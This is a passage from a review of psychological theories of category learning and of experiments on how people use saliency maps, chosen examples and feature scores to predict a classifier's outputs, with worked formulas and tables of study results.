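Rules also help explain why some categories are harder to learn than others. In 1961 Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins took eight figures that varied in shape, color and size, and split them into two groups of four in six different ways. People learned fastest when one feature determined the group. A two-feature rule, such as "black triangles and white squares", came next, followed by splits that fit a one-feature rule with exceptions. People were slowest to learn a split that forced them to memorize all eight figures. Exemplar models can reproduce this order too,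 but only if they assume that learners can shift attention to the features that matter.

### A worked example

A simple example shows how the theories differ. Category A has members at 1, 2 and 9 on a single scale, and category B has members at 5, 6 and 7. The similarity between two items is e^(−d), where d is the distance between them. The task is to classify a new item at 8.5.

An exemplar learner compares the new item with all six members. Its similarities to the members of A are 0.0006, 0.0015 and 0.6065, which add up to 0.609. Almost all of that total comes from the member at 9. Its similarities to the members of B are 0.030, 0.082 and 0.223, which add up to 0.335. The probability of A is therefore 0.609/(0.609 + 0.335), or about 0.64.

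A prototype learner remembers only each category's average, 4 for A and 6 for B. The similarities are 0.011 for A and 0.082 for B, so the probability of A is about 0.12.

A rule learner might decide that anything below 3.5 is in A, with 9 as an exception. The table shows the probability of A under the first two theories and the answer this rule gives.

| Item | Exemplar model | Prototype model | Rule with an exception |
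|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (new) | 0.96 | 0.88 | A |
| 4 (new) | 0.26 | 0.88 | B |
| 8.5 (new) | 0.64 | 0.12 | B, unless it seems close enough to 9 |
| 9 (seen in training) | 0.83 | 0.12 | A |

The item at 4 is A's prototype, but the nearest member of A is 2 units away, and a member of B is 1 unit away. The prototype model is also wrong about 9, which the learner has already seen labeled as A.

The exemplar model's prediction for 8.5 depends on the sensitivity, which is 1 in the table. Doubling the sensitivity raises the probability of A to 0.86. Halving it lowers the probability to 0.47, because the three members of B then count for slightly more than the single close member of A. Someone who vaguely remembers every case may therefore give the same answer as someone who remembers only the averages.

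### Do people start with prototypes?

Beginners seem to expect a category to have a single center. In *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure*, Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak (1986) found that people learned a category faster when its members clustered around one point than when they formed several clusters. Early in training, people learning a category with several clusters responded as if it had only one. A beginner with the categories above would probably do the same and put 8.5 in B.

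*Prototypes in the Mist* (Smith and Minda, 1998) followed this process over hundreds of trials. Participants sorted 14 six-letter nonsense words, such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", into two groups of seven. In the harder version, each group had a prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and one exception that shared five of its six letters with the other group's prototype. Smith and Minda fitted both models to each person's answers separately, because averaging across people can hide prototype learning. They measured each model's error as the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual response rates.

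In their second experiment, which had 560 trials, the prototype model fitted the harder categories better during the first 168 trials, with an average error of 0.47 against 0.56 for the exemplar model. In the last 168 trials, the exemplar model fitted much better, with an error of 0.30 against 0.65. The change was clearest in the exceptions. Participants consistently put them in the wrong group for more than 200 trials, although each had appeared about 16 times with feedback, and learned them only later.

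Exemplar theorists disputed what the early trials prove. Smith and Minda had argued that no version of the basic exemplar model could be as accurate as the participants on prototypes and as inaccurate on exceptions at the same time. Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that this was a fact about how people choose answers, and that it said little about what they store. The basic model assumes that someone who finds A 70% likely answers A 70% of the time, but many people would simply pick the likelier group almost every time. A further parameter, γ, allows for this:

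$$P(A\mid i)=\frac{S_A^{\,\gamma}}{S_A^{\,\gamma}+S_B^{\,\gamma}}$$

S_A and S_B are the item's total similarities to the two groups. If each mismatched letter halves the similarity in Smith and Minda's harder categories, the exemplar model with γ = 1 is right about 84% of the time on prototypes and 42% on exceptions. With γ = 4 and the same stored cases, the figures are over 99% and 21%, the pattern that the basic model couldn't produce.

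This makes the prototype model's early advantage weak evidence that beginners store prototypes, but it isn't strong evidence for exemplars either, since an extra parameter makes any model easier to fit. Nosofsky and Zaki's other objection, that Smith and Minda tested people only on words from the training set, is stronger. When Nosofsky and Zaki added new items, the exemplar model predicted people's answers better than the prototype models did.

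The kind of category matters as well as the amount of practice. In Smith and Minda's third experiment, each category had only four four-letter words, and the categories were less distinct from each other. The prototype model never had an advantage over the exemplar model, and by the last 168 trials its error on the harder categories was 0.73, against 0.13 for the exemplar model. People can easily memorize so few items, and an average helps little when the categories are so similar. The experiment changed both the number of items and the distinctness of the categories, so it can't separate their effects.

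### Memorizers and rule finders

People also differ in how they learn. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues, in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, distinguish exemplar learners, who focus on particular cases and their responses, from rule learners, who look for the pattern behind them. In their main task, people learned to predict one number from another. The correct answers formed a V, but training covered only the part near the bottom. Everyone could predict new values within that range. Rule learners extended the arms of the V beyond it, while exemplar learners kept giving answers like those they had seen in training.

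Another task, described in *A Special Issue Introduction*, a 2026 overview of cognitive psychology in education, uses invented words such as "blasimark", an animal, and "spaksvot", a plant. All the animal words end in "k" and all the plant words in "t". When asked about "blasimart", people who say they memorized the words tend to call it an animal because it looks like "blasimark", but under the rule it is a plant. People who memorize the words and people who learn the rule can both score perfectly on the training words.

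Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, gave people five tasks of this kind and three tests of working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. They found that people's tendency towards rules or exemplars carried over from one task to another and was unrelated to working memory. Earlier results were mixed. In McDaniel's original research, working memory and fluid intelligence together accounted for 10.4% of the variance in learner type. Herzog and Goldwater point out that both strategies can succeed during training in these tasks, so people with good working memory don't need to look for a rule.

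In university biology and chemistry courses, rule learners and exemplar learners did equally well on exam questions about material they had already seen, but rule learners did better on questions that applied it to something new. In an experiment by Goldwater and colleagues, rule learners found the underlying relation when consecutive items usually came from the same category, which made them easy to compare, but relied on surface features when the categories alternated more often. The order made no difference to exemplar learners. These tendencies can change. Prompts to compare cases can help people find rules, and some people switch strategies when their first one works badly.

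Poor memory for individual cases doesn't always prevent people from learning a category. In a 1993 study by Knowlton and Squire, people with amnesia classified dot patterns about as well as other participants, but were much worse at recognizing which patterns they had seen. This suggested that a separate system learns prototypes, but Nosofsky and Zaki showed in 1998 that a single exemplar model with lower sensitivity could explain both results. People can often tell two categories apart using memories that are too imprecise to identify a particular pattern.

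### Models that allow both

A learner can remember more than one prototype for a category without remembering every case. In the worked example, a learner could remember two prototypes for A, at 1.5 and 9, and one for B, at 6. If each prototype is weighted by the number of cases it represents, the probability that 8.5 belongs to A is 0.71, so two prototypes for A are enough to avoid the mistake that a single average causes.

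People can also combine a prototype with cases. In 1984 Medin, Mark Altom and Timothy Murphy taught some participants from cases alone and told others the prototypes as well. Those who had the prototypes classified items by their similarity to both the prototypes and the cases they remembered.

MacLellan and colleagues' 2026 theory produces both kinds of behavior from one principle, which is that people form the categories that tell them most about an item's features. They built the theory into Cobweb, a program that arranges cases in a tree. Each leaf is a single case, and each node above it summarizes the cases below, much like a prototype. To classify an item x, the program gives the most weight to the nodes c with the highest pointwise mutual information:

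$$\mathrm{PMI}(c,x)=\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}$$

This is high when the item is much more probable within the node than in general. Those nodes can be leaves, broad summaries or a mix of both.

The balance depends on a smoothing parameter, α, which adds α imaginary observations of every feature value to each node. If a feature has two possible values, a leaf with one case assigns that case's value a probability of 0.92 when α is 0.1, but only 0.60 when α is 2. A node with six cases that all share a value still assigns it 0.80 when α is 2, so a high α favors prototypes until enough cases accumulate.

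With α set to 2, the program reproduced the shift in Smith and Minda's second experiment, including the long period in which people misclassified the exceptions. With α below 0.6, it classified the exceptions correctly from the start. MacLellan and colleagues chose 2 because it produced the shift, and they used 1 and 0.1 for the other two sets of experiments they simulated. The theory can therefore fit both kinds of learning, but it doesn't yet predict when a person will change from one to the other.

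*End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior* (Singh, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) tested prototype and exemplar models on natural images instead of nonsense words. Singh and colleagues trained neural networks to classify small photographs of ten kinds of things, such as cats, ships and trucks. Some networks had one learned center per category, like a prototype model, some had as many centers as training images, like an exemplar model, and some had a number in between. The researchers compared the networks' probabilities with more than 500,000 human judgments, about 50 for each of 10,000 images. The table gives the average error for two network designs, with lower values meaning a closer match to people.

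| Type of model | All-CNN | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Prototypes (best version) | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Several centers per category | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Exemplars | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Prototypes and exemplars were nearly tied, and an intermediate number of centers did best with one of the designs. That lead is partly due to selection, because Singh and colleagues tried many numbers of centers and reported the best. Each network also learned its own representation of the images, which could make a single prototype work well for a category that would otherwise need several. The participants had known what cats and ships look like since childhood, so their answers are weak evidence of how people learn an unfamiliar category from a few examples.

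Rocks come closer to that situation, since most people can't tell the types apart until someone teaches them. *Robert M. Nosofsky's home page* at Indiana University lists a long series of experiments on natural-science categories. In 2022, Nosofsky, Brian Meagher and Parhesh Kumar compared the two theories on rock types, under conditions that should have favored prototypes, such as large categories and a delay before the test. The exemplar model still predicted people's answers better. But features can help people learn too. In 2019, Toshiya Miyatsu and colleagues found that highlighting them improved the learning of natural-science categories.

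## How do people turn an explanation into a prediction of what the model will do?

People who read an explanation of a model's output usually have their own view of the case. They may think an applicant deserves a loan, or see that a photograph shows a barn, and they have some idea of which facts or pixels should matter. Researchers have proposed three psychological models of how people combine these expectations with a saliency map, a few chosen examples or a list of feature scores. They tested all three models on people who had to predict a real classifier's output.

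### Starting from one's own judgment

Without an explanation, people mostly assume that the model will judge a case as they would, which is called belief projection. In the image experiment described earlier, people who saw no explanations predicted most of the classifier's correct outputs but only a third of its errors. Yang and colleagues had seven raters say whether they could tell the two possible categories apart. Participants predicted correct outputs better when the categories were familiar, such as barn and flagpole, and predicted errors better when the categories were unfamiliar, such as two breeds of terrier.

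These results would look much the same if people simply assumed that the classifier is usually right. Someone looking at a photograph of a barn would predict "barn" whether they expected the classifier to agree with them or to be correct. The assumption that AI is usually right is also common. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate how well AI systems perform relative to themselves, and that they expect a system that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this.

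Questions without a right answer can separate the two assumptions. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, gave people economic choices that involved risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. Participants made each choice themselves and then predicted what GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus if they came close. On every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individual predictions also followed individual tastes, so people who chose differently themselves expected different things from the same model. He and colleagues describe a person's prediction as

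$$\rho\,a+(1-\rho)\,\bar a+r\,b$$

where a is the person's own choice, ā is the average human choice, and b is the difference between the AI's choice and that average. Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose people give away \$3 out of \$10 on average and the AI gives away \$5. If ρ is 0.3 and r is 0.25, someone who would give \$1 predicts \$2.90, and someone who would give \$5 predicts \$4.10. The experiment ruled out both ρ = 0 and r = 1.

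Experience with generative AI did not noticeably reduce this projection or make predictions more accurate. People projected their own choices onto other humans about as strongly, but their predictions of other humans were much more accurate, presumably because other humans are more like them. Newer models may behave more as people expect, which would shrink b. A person's own taste would still influence their predictions, though, since people with different tastes would be predicting the same output.

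### Comparing a saliency map with the one you would draw

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned belief projection into a theory of how people read saliency maps. It assumes that people imagine the map they would draw to justify each possible label. If the displayed map looks like the one they would draw for "quill", they become more confident that the classifier answered "quill". Bayes' rule combines this comparison with what they expected beforehand:

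$$P(c\mid m,x)=\frac{p(m\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(m\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}$$

$$p(m\mid c,x)=\lambda\,\exp\bigl[-\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{sim}(m,m_c))\bigr]$$

Here x is the photograph, c is a possible label, m is the displayed map, and m_c is the map that people would draw for c. P(c | x) is the probability people gave c before seeing any map. The similarity is 1 if two maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap at all. The exponential comes from Shepard's law. The theory's only adjustable number, λ, sets how strongly a mismatch counts.

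In one trial, participants had to predict whether the classifier had answered "toaster" or "quill". Most expected "toaster" until they saw the map, then switched to "quill", which was correct. To see how the theory produces such a change, suppose that the initial probability of "quill" is 0.20, the map has a similarity of 0.9 to the drawn quill map and 0.4 to the drawn toaster map, and λ is 4. The probability of "quill" then rises to 0.65. A blurry map with a similarity of 0.6 to both drawings would leave the probability at 0.20. So would a sharp map if people would draw the same region for both labels, as they might for two breeds of dog.

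The test used 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had mislabeled. One group of 41 people predicted the classifier's answers without maps, and their predictions supplied the initial probabilities. Another group of 46 predicted its answers with maps. Of the other participants, 65 drew the regions they considered important for the true label, and 72 drew those for the alternative.

| | Fidelity without maps | Fidelity with maps | Theory's prediction with maps |
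|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| Classifier right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

The theory reproduced the pattern without using any information about which outputs were wrong. Across photographs, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual fidelity. But much of that agreement comes from the initial probabilities, which already separate the photographs people found predictable from the rest. A version that ignored the maps had a mean squared error only 0.014 higher, on a scale where answers range from 0 to 1. The difference was statistically significant, so the comparison with imagined maps does improve the predictions slightly.

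The drawings are also a weak point. Yang and colleagues told one group to enclose the object named by the true label, and asked the other which regions "the robot" had attended to. They excluded 95 of the 160 people in the true-label group because their drawings were too far from the consensus. The theory therefore uses an average drawing, and people with an unusual idea of which region is important may read a map quite differently.

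Of the 89 maps, 33 made people worse at predicting what the classifier would do. If the theory is right, even a faithful map can have this effect, for instance when the classifier mislabels a photograph while relying on the region that people associate with the true label.

### Choosing examples for a simulated learner

Bayesian Teaching works in the other direction. Instead of asking what people conclude from a given explanation, it searches for the explanation that should lead a learner to the right conclusion. The learner is a simulated one, and the right conclusion is the label that the classifier actually gave. Each set of examples gets a probability of selection proportional to

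$$f_L=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

Each set contains two examples of the category that the classifier chose and two of the alternative. p₁ is how probable the photograph being classified is as another member of the chosen category, given only that category's two examples. p₂ is the same measure for the alternative, given only its two examples.

Yang and colleagues used a version of the classifier itself as the learner. It converts each photograph into a list of numbers and estimates the center of a category from the two examples. If a photograph had only a single number, u, the learner would expect further members to follow a normal distribution with

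$$\text{mean}=\frac{\psi\,(u_1+u_2)}{2\psi+1},\qquad \text{variance}=1+\frac{\psi}{2\psi+1}$$

where u₁ and u₂ are the two examples and ψ is how much categories differ from each other compared with the spread within a category. This is essentially a prototype learner, since only the sum of the two examples matters.

The examples that teach this learner best may be far from typical. Suppose ψ is 4, barns usually have values around −2.5 and flagpoles around 2.5, and the classifier has mistaken a barn at −1 for a flagpole. After seeing two typical flagpoles, at 2 and 3, and two typical barns, at −3 and −2, the learner gives the answer "flagpole" a probability of only 0.04. With unusual flagpoles at −1 and 0 and extreme barns at −4 and −3, the probability is 0.81, so to teach someone about the error, the method has to find flagpoles that look like the misclassified barn.

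For each of the experiment's 150 photographs, the researchers drew 1,000 random pairs from each category, which gave a million possible sets of four examples. "Helpful" sets had a value of f_L above 0.8, while "random" sets were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so some of them pointed to the wrong answer. To make the saliency maps, the program applied the same idea to pixels. It hid random parts of a photograph 1,000 times and gave more weight to the parts whose presence led the network to the label in question.

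The 631 participants were divided among 15 conditions. These varied in their examples (helpful, random or none), saliency maps (one of two styles, or none) and category names (real, or "Category A" and "Category B"). Nobody received feedback. The table compares people who saw no explanations with those who saw helpful examples, maps and real names. The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | No explanations (76 people) | Helpful examples and maps (66 people) |
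|---|---|---|
| Fidelity when the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Fidelity when the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall fidelity in the experiment | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Overall fidelity if the classifier were right 90% of the time | 80.0% | 75.4% |

Explanations improved overall fidelity only because two thirds of the classifier's outputs in the experiment were errors. If the rates in the first two rows stayed the same, explanations would help overall only with a classifier that was wrong more than about 36% of the time. Even with full explanations, people predicted fewer of the classifier's errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

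Maps and examples affected people's predictions differently. Across all conditions, maps raised the odds that people would predict the model's errors by about 54% and cut the odds that they would predict its correct outputs by about 43%. In both cases, maps made people less likely to expect the model to give the true label, especially for familiar categories. Someone who knows what a barn looks like can notice that the map highlights the weathervane and suspect that the model has made a mistake.

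Showing people examples had no significant effect on fidelity, whether the classifier was right or wrong. But compared with random sets of examples, helpful sets more than doubled the odds that people predicted the classifier's output when it was right, with no clear effect when it was wrong (p = 0.08). Examples helped most when the categories were unfamiliar and the classifier was right.

The examples may have taught people about terriers rather than about the classifier. Two pictures of each breed help a person tell the breeds apart, and a person who can do that will predict the classifier correctly whenever it is correct. In the terms used earlier, the examples improved people's approximation of f, the true answer, and this improved their approximation of g where the two agreed. If people had learned how the classifier differs from them, helpful examples should also have helped them predict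 its errors.

The comparison with random sets also overstates how much ordinary example-based explanations would help. Many of the random sets were misleading, and the program chose the helpful ones because they pointed to the classifier's answer on the same photograph that people had to predict. The experiment therefore shows that people can use four well-chosen pictures to predict the classifier's answer on that photograph. It does not show whether they could use those pictures to predict its answer on the next photograph without help.

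### Adding up scores or remembering cases

The third psychological model covers tables of facts instead of photographs. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, began by watching 20 students think aloud while they predicted a classifier's output from five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. Some students saw unsigned importance scores, which show how much an attribute counted but not in which direction. Others saw signed attributions, which also show the direction. The students used four strategies:

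- They picked a few attributes that seemed to matter in general and recalled earlier cases with similar values, ignoring any explanation.
- They looked at the attributes with the highest scores for this case and recalled earlier cases with similar values on those.
- They added up the evidence for each label, supplying the directions from memory if the scores were unsigned.
- They looked for patterns in the scores alone, such as acidity outranking alcohol, and ignored the attributes' actual values.

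CoAX simulates each strategy. The strategies that rely on recall use the generalized context model from the previous section, with an added term for forgetting. The similarity between the current case x and a remembered case x′ is

$$S(x,x')=e^{-\alpha\,d(x,x')+A},\qquad A=-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\Delta t$$

where d is the distance between the cases, α is how sharply the person distinguishes them, and Δt is the time since the person saw x′. A case from nine minutes ago therefore counts a third as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago, and people lose cases entirely once A falls below a threshold. The strategies differ in which attributes go into d, or in using scores instead of attribute values.

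Adding up the evidence follows a separate formula:

$$P(\text{label 1})=\sigma\Bigl(\zeta\sum_r a_r\,y_r\Bigr)$$

Here a_r is the size of attribute r's score, y_r is +1 or −1 depending on the label it supports, ζ is the person's sensitivity to the total, and σ is a curve that converts the total into a probability. Suppose alcohol has a score of 0.5 for label 1, while sulphates and acidity have scores of 0.4 and 0.3 for label 2. With ζ at 2.8, its average in the study, the probability of label 1 is 0.36. If the scores are unsigned and the person wrongly remembers that sulphates support label 1, the probability rises to 0.84, which reverses the prediction.

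The main study had 335 online participants, each working with one of three datasets. In each of two sessions, they predicted the classifier's answers for ten cases and saw its actual answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 36 more cases without feedback, half of them with the explanation on the screen. The table shows how often their predictions were correct.

| Training and test | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
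|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attributions, also visible in the test | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Unsigned importance, also visible in the test | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed attributions, hidden in the test | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Unsigned importance, hidden in the test | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| No explanations | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Signed attributions were clearly the best format while they stayed on the screen, but they nearly give the answer. The explanations for the forest data used SHAP scores, which add up to the model's output, so a person can add up the bars to get the prediction without knowing anything about forests or the model. Once the bars disappeared, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 56.6%, slightly below that of people who had never seen an explanation.

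Bin Rawshan and colleagues report as a general trend that people who trained with explanations did better than those who trained without them, even after the explanations were removed. But in their pairwise tests, only one of the six comparisons was significant, the one for unsigned importance on the wine data. The study was not well suited to finding this effect because it assigned only about one participant in seven, or roughly 16 people per dataset, to the condition without explanations.

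The format of the explanation strongly influenced which strategy people used. Excluding the 14% of participants whose answers looked random, everyone who saw signed attributions added them up, and everyone without explanations relied on a few attributes and remembered cases. When people could no longer see the signed attributions, between 32% and 65% of them, depending on the dataset, kept trying to add up evidence, and the rest went back to remembered cases. Among people shown unsigned importance scores, 37% to 39% added up the evidence, 18% to 37% recalled cases similar on the highlighted attributes, 22% to 35% ignored the scores, and 3% to 7% looked for patterns in the scores alone.

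Adding up the evidence was also the most accurate strategy with unsigned scores, and ignoring the scores was generally the least accurate. This doesn't prove that teaching everyone to add would help, because the people who worked out the directions may already have understood the task better.

CoAX's simulated participants reproduced these differences closely. Their average accuracy correlated with that of real people at 0.988 across formats, and at 0.952 across strategies on the income data. But the simulation's settings and mix of strategies came from the same people it was compared with. Correlation also does not reflect constant gaps, and on the income data, simulated participants were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate than real ones in every condition. For signed attributions, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbor program matched individual answers better than CoAX on a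 measure that penalizes extra parameters. CoAX is more convincing as a description of people's strategies than as a precise forecast of their individual answers.

The study had no condition with example-based explanations, so it can't show whether examples or features work better. All participants learned from the same cases with feedback, and some also saw attribution scores. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that CoAX could treat a displayed example as one more remembered case, though nobody has tested this. Under the similarity formula, the displayed example would have an advantage over the other cases because it stays on the screen and can't fade from memory.

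### Filling in the reasons

All three psychological models predict which answer a person will give, but not what the person thinks the AI model was doing. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people understand a model's behavior much as they understand a person's. They look for something in the world that influenced the model, how the model interpreted it, and a case in which the model would have acted differently. Suppose a self-driving car speeds because dirt on its camera made it read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The dirt is the influence, the misreading is the interpretation, and a clean camera is the contrast. When an explanation leaves out one of these parts, people fill it in themselves, often without noticing.

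Feature attributions usually don't show how to interpret a highlighted feature or what to contrast it with. Suppose a model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the explanation highlights "Mexican". One reader may think the country matters and expect a different result for "Indian", while another may think the kind of food matters and expect a different result for "fish". Both readings fit the highlight but lead to different predictions.

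Examples also leave readers to infer which features the model relied on, and the same example can lead them to different conclusions depending on the prediction it explains. Suppose a model that decides whether an animal is a carnivore correctly classifies a cat, and the explanation is a training photograph of a tiger. A reader may conclude that the model recognizes the cat family, or that it relies on striped fur. If the model then wrongly decides that a lion isn't a carnivore, and the explanation is the same photograph, the reader is likely to look for differences between the lion and the tiger, and the obvious one is stripes.

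Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if further observations of the model don't contradict the theory the reader formed from it. They recommend letting people try other inputs, so that they soon find cases that contradict a wrong theory. They didn't test this conceptual account on users, but two other studies support parts of it. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people who watched programs learn by trial and error described them as having goals and weighing their options, rather than just reacting. The two experiments in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions* used an AI system that predicted salaries. People who also read how a different input would have changed the prediction came to believe more strongly that the factors involved cause higher or lower salaries in real life. Their opinion of how well those factors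 predict salaries did not change in the same way. The explanation described only the system's predictions, so the participants had inferred the causal link themselves.

### Do prototypes suit the way people think?

Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that prototypes are the most natural explanation for people without technical training. They draw on Rosch's work and on how doctors compare a patient with a mental picture of a typical case of a disease. With a list of feature scores, people have to do arithmetic, which is slow and tiring, and those who can't keep up may just trust the output. With a prototype, they can see at a glance whether a case fits. If the model's prototype clashes with their own idea of a typical case, the surprise should make them stop and check. Karolczak and Stefanowski want prototypes to complement feature scores, and would reserve the scores for cases that need a closer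 look.

The psychological premise is weaker than this suggests. As the previous section described, exemplar models often predict people's classifications better than prototype models, especially after practice or when a category has exceptions. Beginners do seem to expect a category to have a single center, which favors prototypes for someone new to a model. But the ease of learning prototypes is no advantage if the model's classes don't have a single center.

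Participants in the CoAX study also had little trouble with the arithmetic. Everyone who saw signed attributions and wasn't answering at random added them up, at least roughly, and their predictions were more accurate than anyone else's. But the study used only five attributes, while Karolczak and Stefanowski are mainly concerned with tables that have dozens or hundreds of columns.

The Bayesian Teaching experiment is more direct evidence against the idea that a clash with a prototype will alert people to errors. Saliency maps helped people predict errors, but examples as such did not. This test isn't decisive, because the program chose examples to suit each photograph and many of them would have been poor prototypes, but it is the closest evidence available. Karolczak and Stefanowski themselves say that the cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in practical, high-pressure settings.

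Karolczak and Stefanowski's most promising proposal is to show prototypical parts of a table. Each part is a few features with specific ranges that the model treats as a unit, such as an income between \$15,000 and \$25,000 together with debts above \$5,000. In the small loan model used earlier, a reader went wrong by adding up separate SHAP scores for savings and debts. Showing "savings and no debts" as a single part would prevent that mistake. The improvement would come from naming the right combination of features, so it would be little evidence that examples themselves help. Few existing methods can find such parts in tables, and Karolczak and Stefanowski present no experiment in which people use them.

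### What to expect from each format

The psychological models and experiments suggest when each format should help most. Researchers have directly tested only the last two predictions in the table with people, in both cases using image classifiers.

| Situation | Format that should help most | Why | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, in which each feature adds the same amount in every case | Signed feature attributions | People add up the scores, and for such a model the sums also work for new cases | Inferred. CoAX confirms the adding, but not that it carries over to new cases |
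| Model with exceptions to its general pattern | Individual examples that include the exceptions | Sums and averages both hide exceptions, while people can memorize a few | Inferred from experiments on category learning |
| Compact classes, each clustered around one center | One prototype per class | Beginners expect a single center, and here they are right | Inferred from experiments on category learning |
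| Unfamiliar categories, when the model is right | Examples chosen to point to the model's answer | They help people tell the categories apart | Tested in the Bayesian Teaching experiment |
| Model errors, especially on familiar categories | Saliency maps | People notice when the highlighted region is not the one they would have chosen | Tested in both image experiments. The effect of familiarity comes from the Bayesian Teaching experiment alone |

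## Which kind of explanation makes people better at predicting a model?

Experiments in which people predict a model's outputs rarely compare examples with feature scores, and most compare one kind of explanation with none. The main exception is Hase and Bansal's experiment with students, in which feature scores helped with tabular data, prototypes helped with altered inputs, and nothing clearly helped with text. The experiment was too small to show that either kind is better.

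### Tables and text

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some students predicted whether a neural network would call a sentence from a movie review positive or negative. Others predicted whether a network would decide, from a personal record, that someone earned more than \$50,000 a year. Ten students came back for a second round with different data and a different method. There were five kinds of explanation:

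- LIME listed five words or fields with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, meaning a few words or fields that make the same output very likely whenever they are present.
- Prototype showed the most similar prototype, along with some feature scores.
- Decision Boundary changed the case step by step until the output flipped.
- Composite combined the other four.

The table shows how many percentage points students gained or lost after seeing explanations. Bold marks the two changes that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

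| | Text | Tables | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data. Both pairs of columns contain the same answers, grouped differently, so they don't show whether LIME's gain on tables came from forward simulation, counterfactual simulation or both.

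Both significant gains are imprecise, because each combination of method and data had only about four student tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 20 points for LIME on tabular data and from 1 to 18 points for prototypes in counterfactual simulation. The table contains 20 comparisons, so on average one would be significant even if no explanation had any effect.

The differences between methods are even less certain. LIME beat prototypes by 9.6 points on tabular data, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points if the two groups are treated as independent. Prototypes beat LIME by 4.3 points in counterfactual simulation, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The students in the prototype group also predicted a different network from the other students. Their network classifies each case by its closest prototype. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks,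 but it may have been easier or harder for students to learn.

LIME probably did better on tables because every case has the same fields. A student who learns that a field counts heavily can use that for the next person, but a weight for "bittersweet" doesn't help with a review that lacks the word. For example, in one counterfactual question, the network had rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the altered version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule required "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME gave every word a weight below 0.04, so its weights gave no reason to expect a different output. The prototype was another positive review, with no words marked as important. The output did change, and only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

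Prototypes worked better for a review that said a film was bad but had a funny moment or two. The network rated the review as positive. The closest prototype was also a complaint followed by "but" and some praise, and the altered review kept that structure. When people saw LIME or the prototype, they correctly predicted that the output would stay the same in 5 of 6 answers, up from 3 of 6.

Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the case in question, as in the counterfactual test. In the forward test, students had to remember them. The 16 explained cases could also show a student at most 16 of the network's prototypes, which numbered 80 for text (40 per class) and 40 for tables (20 per class).

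### Knowing the deciding factor

A rule might be easier to remember than a prototype. To test this, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, invented a system that advises people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. They divided 45 people without diabetes into three groups. The first saw rules that gave the value, such as a temperature, at which the advice would change. The second saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been correct and another where different advice had been correct. The third saw no explanations. Everyone studied 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted its advice in 30 new ones without explanations. They also chose which of three factors had decided the advice.

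People who saw rules were better at naming the deciding factor (p < 0.001), while examples made no detectable difference (p = 0.80). But the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice (p = 0.26). Compared with people who saw no explanations, people who saw rules also felt they understood the system better, but across all participants this feeling did not correlate with accuracy.

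Knowing the deciding factor didn't help people predict the dose, which seems surprising because each factor always pushed it in the same direction. Exercise lowered it and lack of sleep raised it. But with only two possible answers, people could be right for the wrong reason, for example by crediting caffeine, which the system ignored, when alcohol was the deciding factor. The system was also fairly intuitive, since even without explanations people named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Van der Waa and colleagues add that people might need to see more than 18 situations before examples help, since they have to infer the threshold from the examples.

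In a second experiment, with 45 different people, the advice was wrong a third of the time. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly improved their decisions.

### When a score answers a different question

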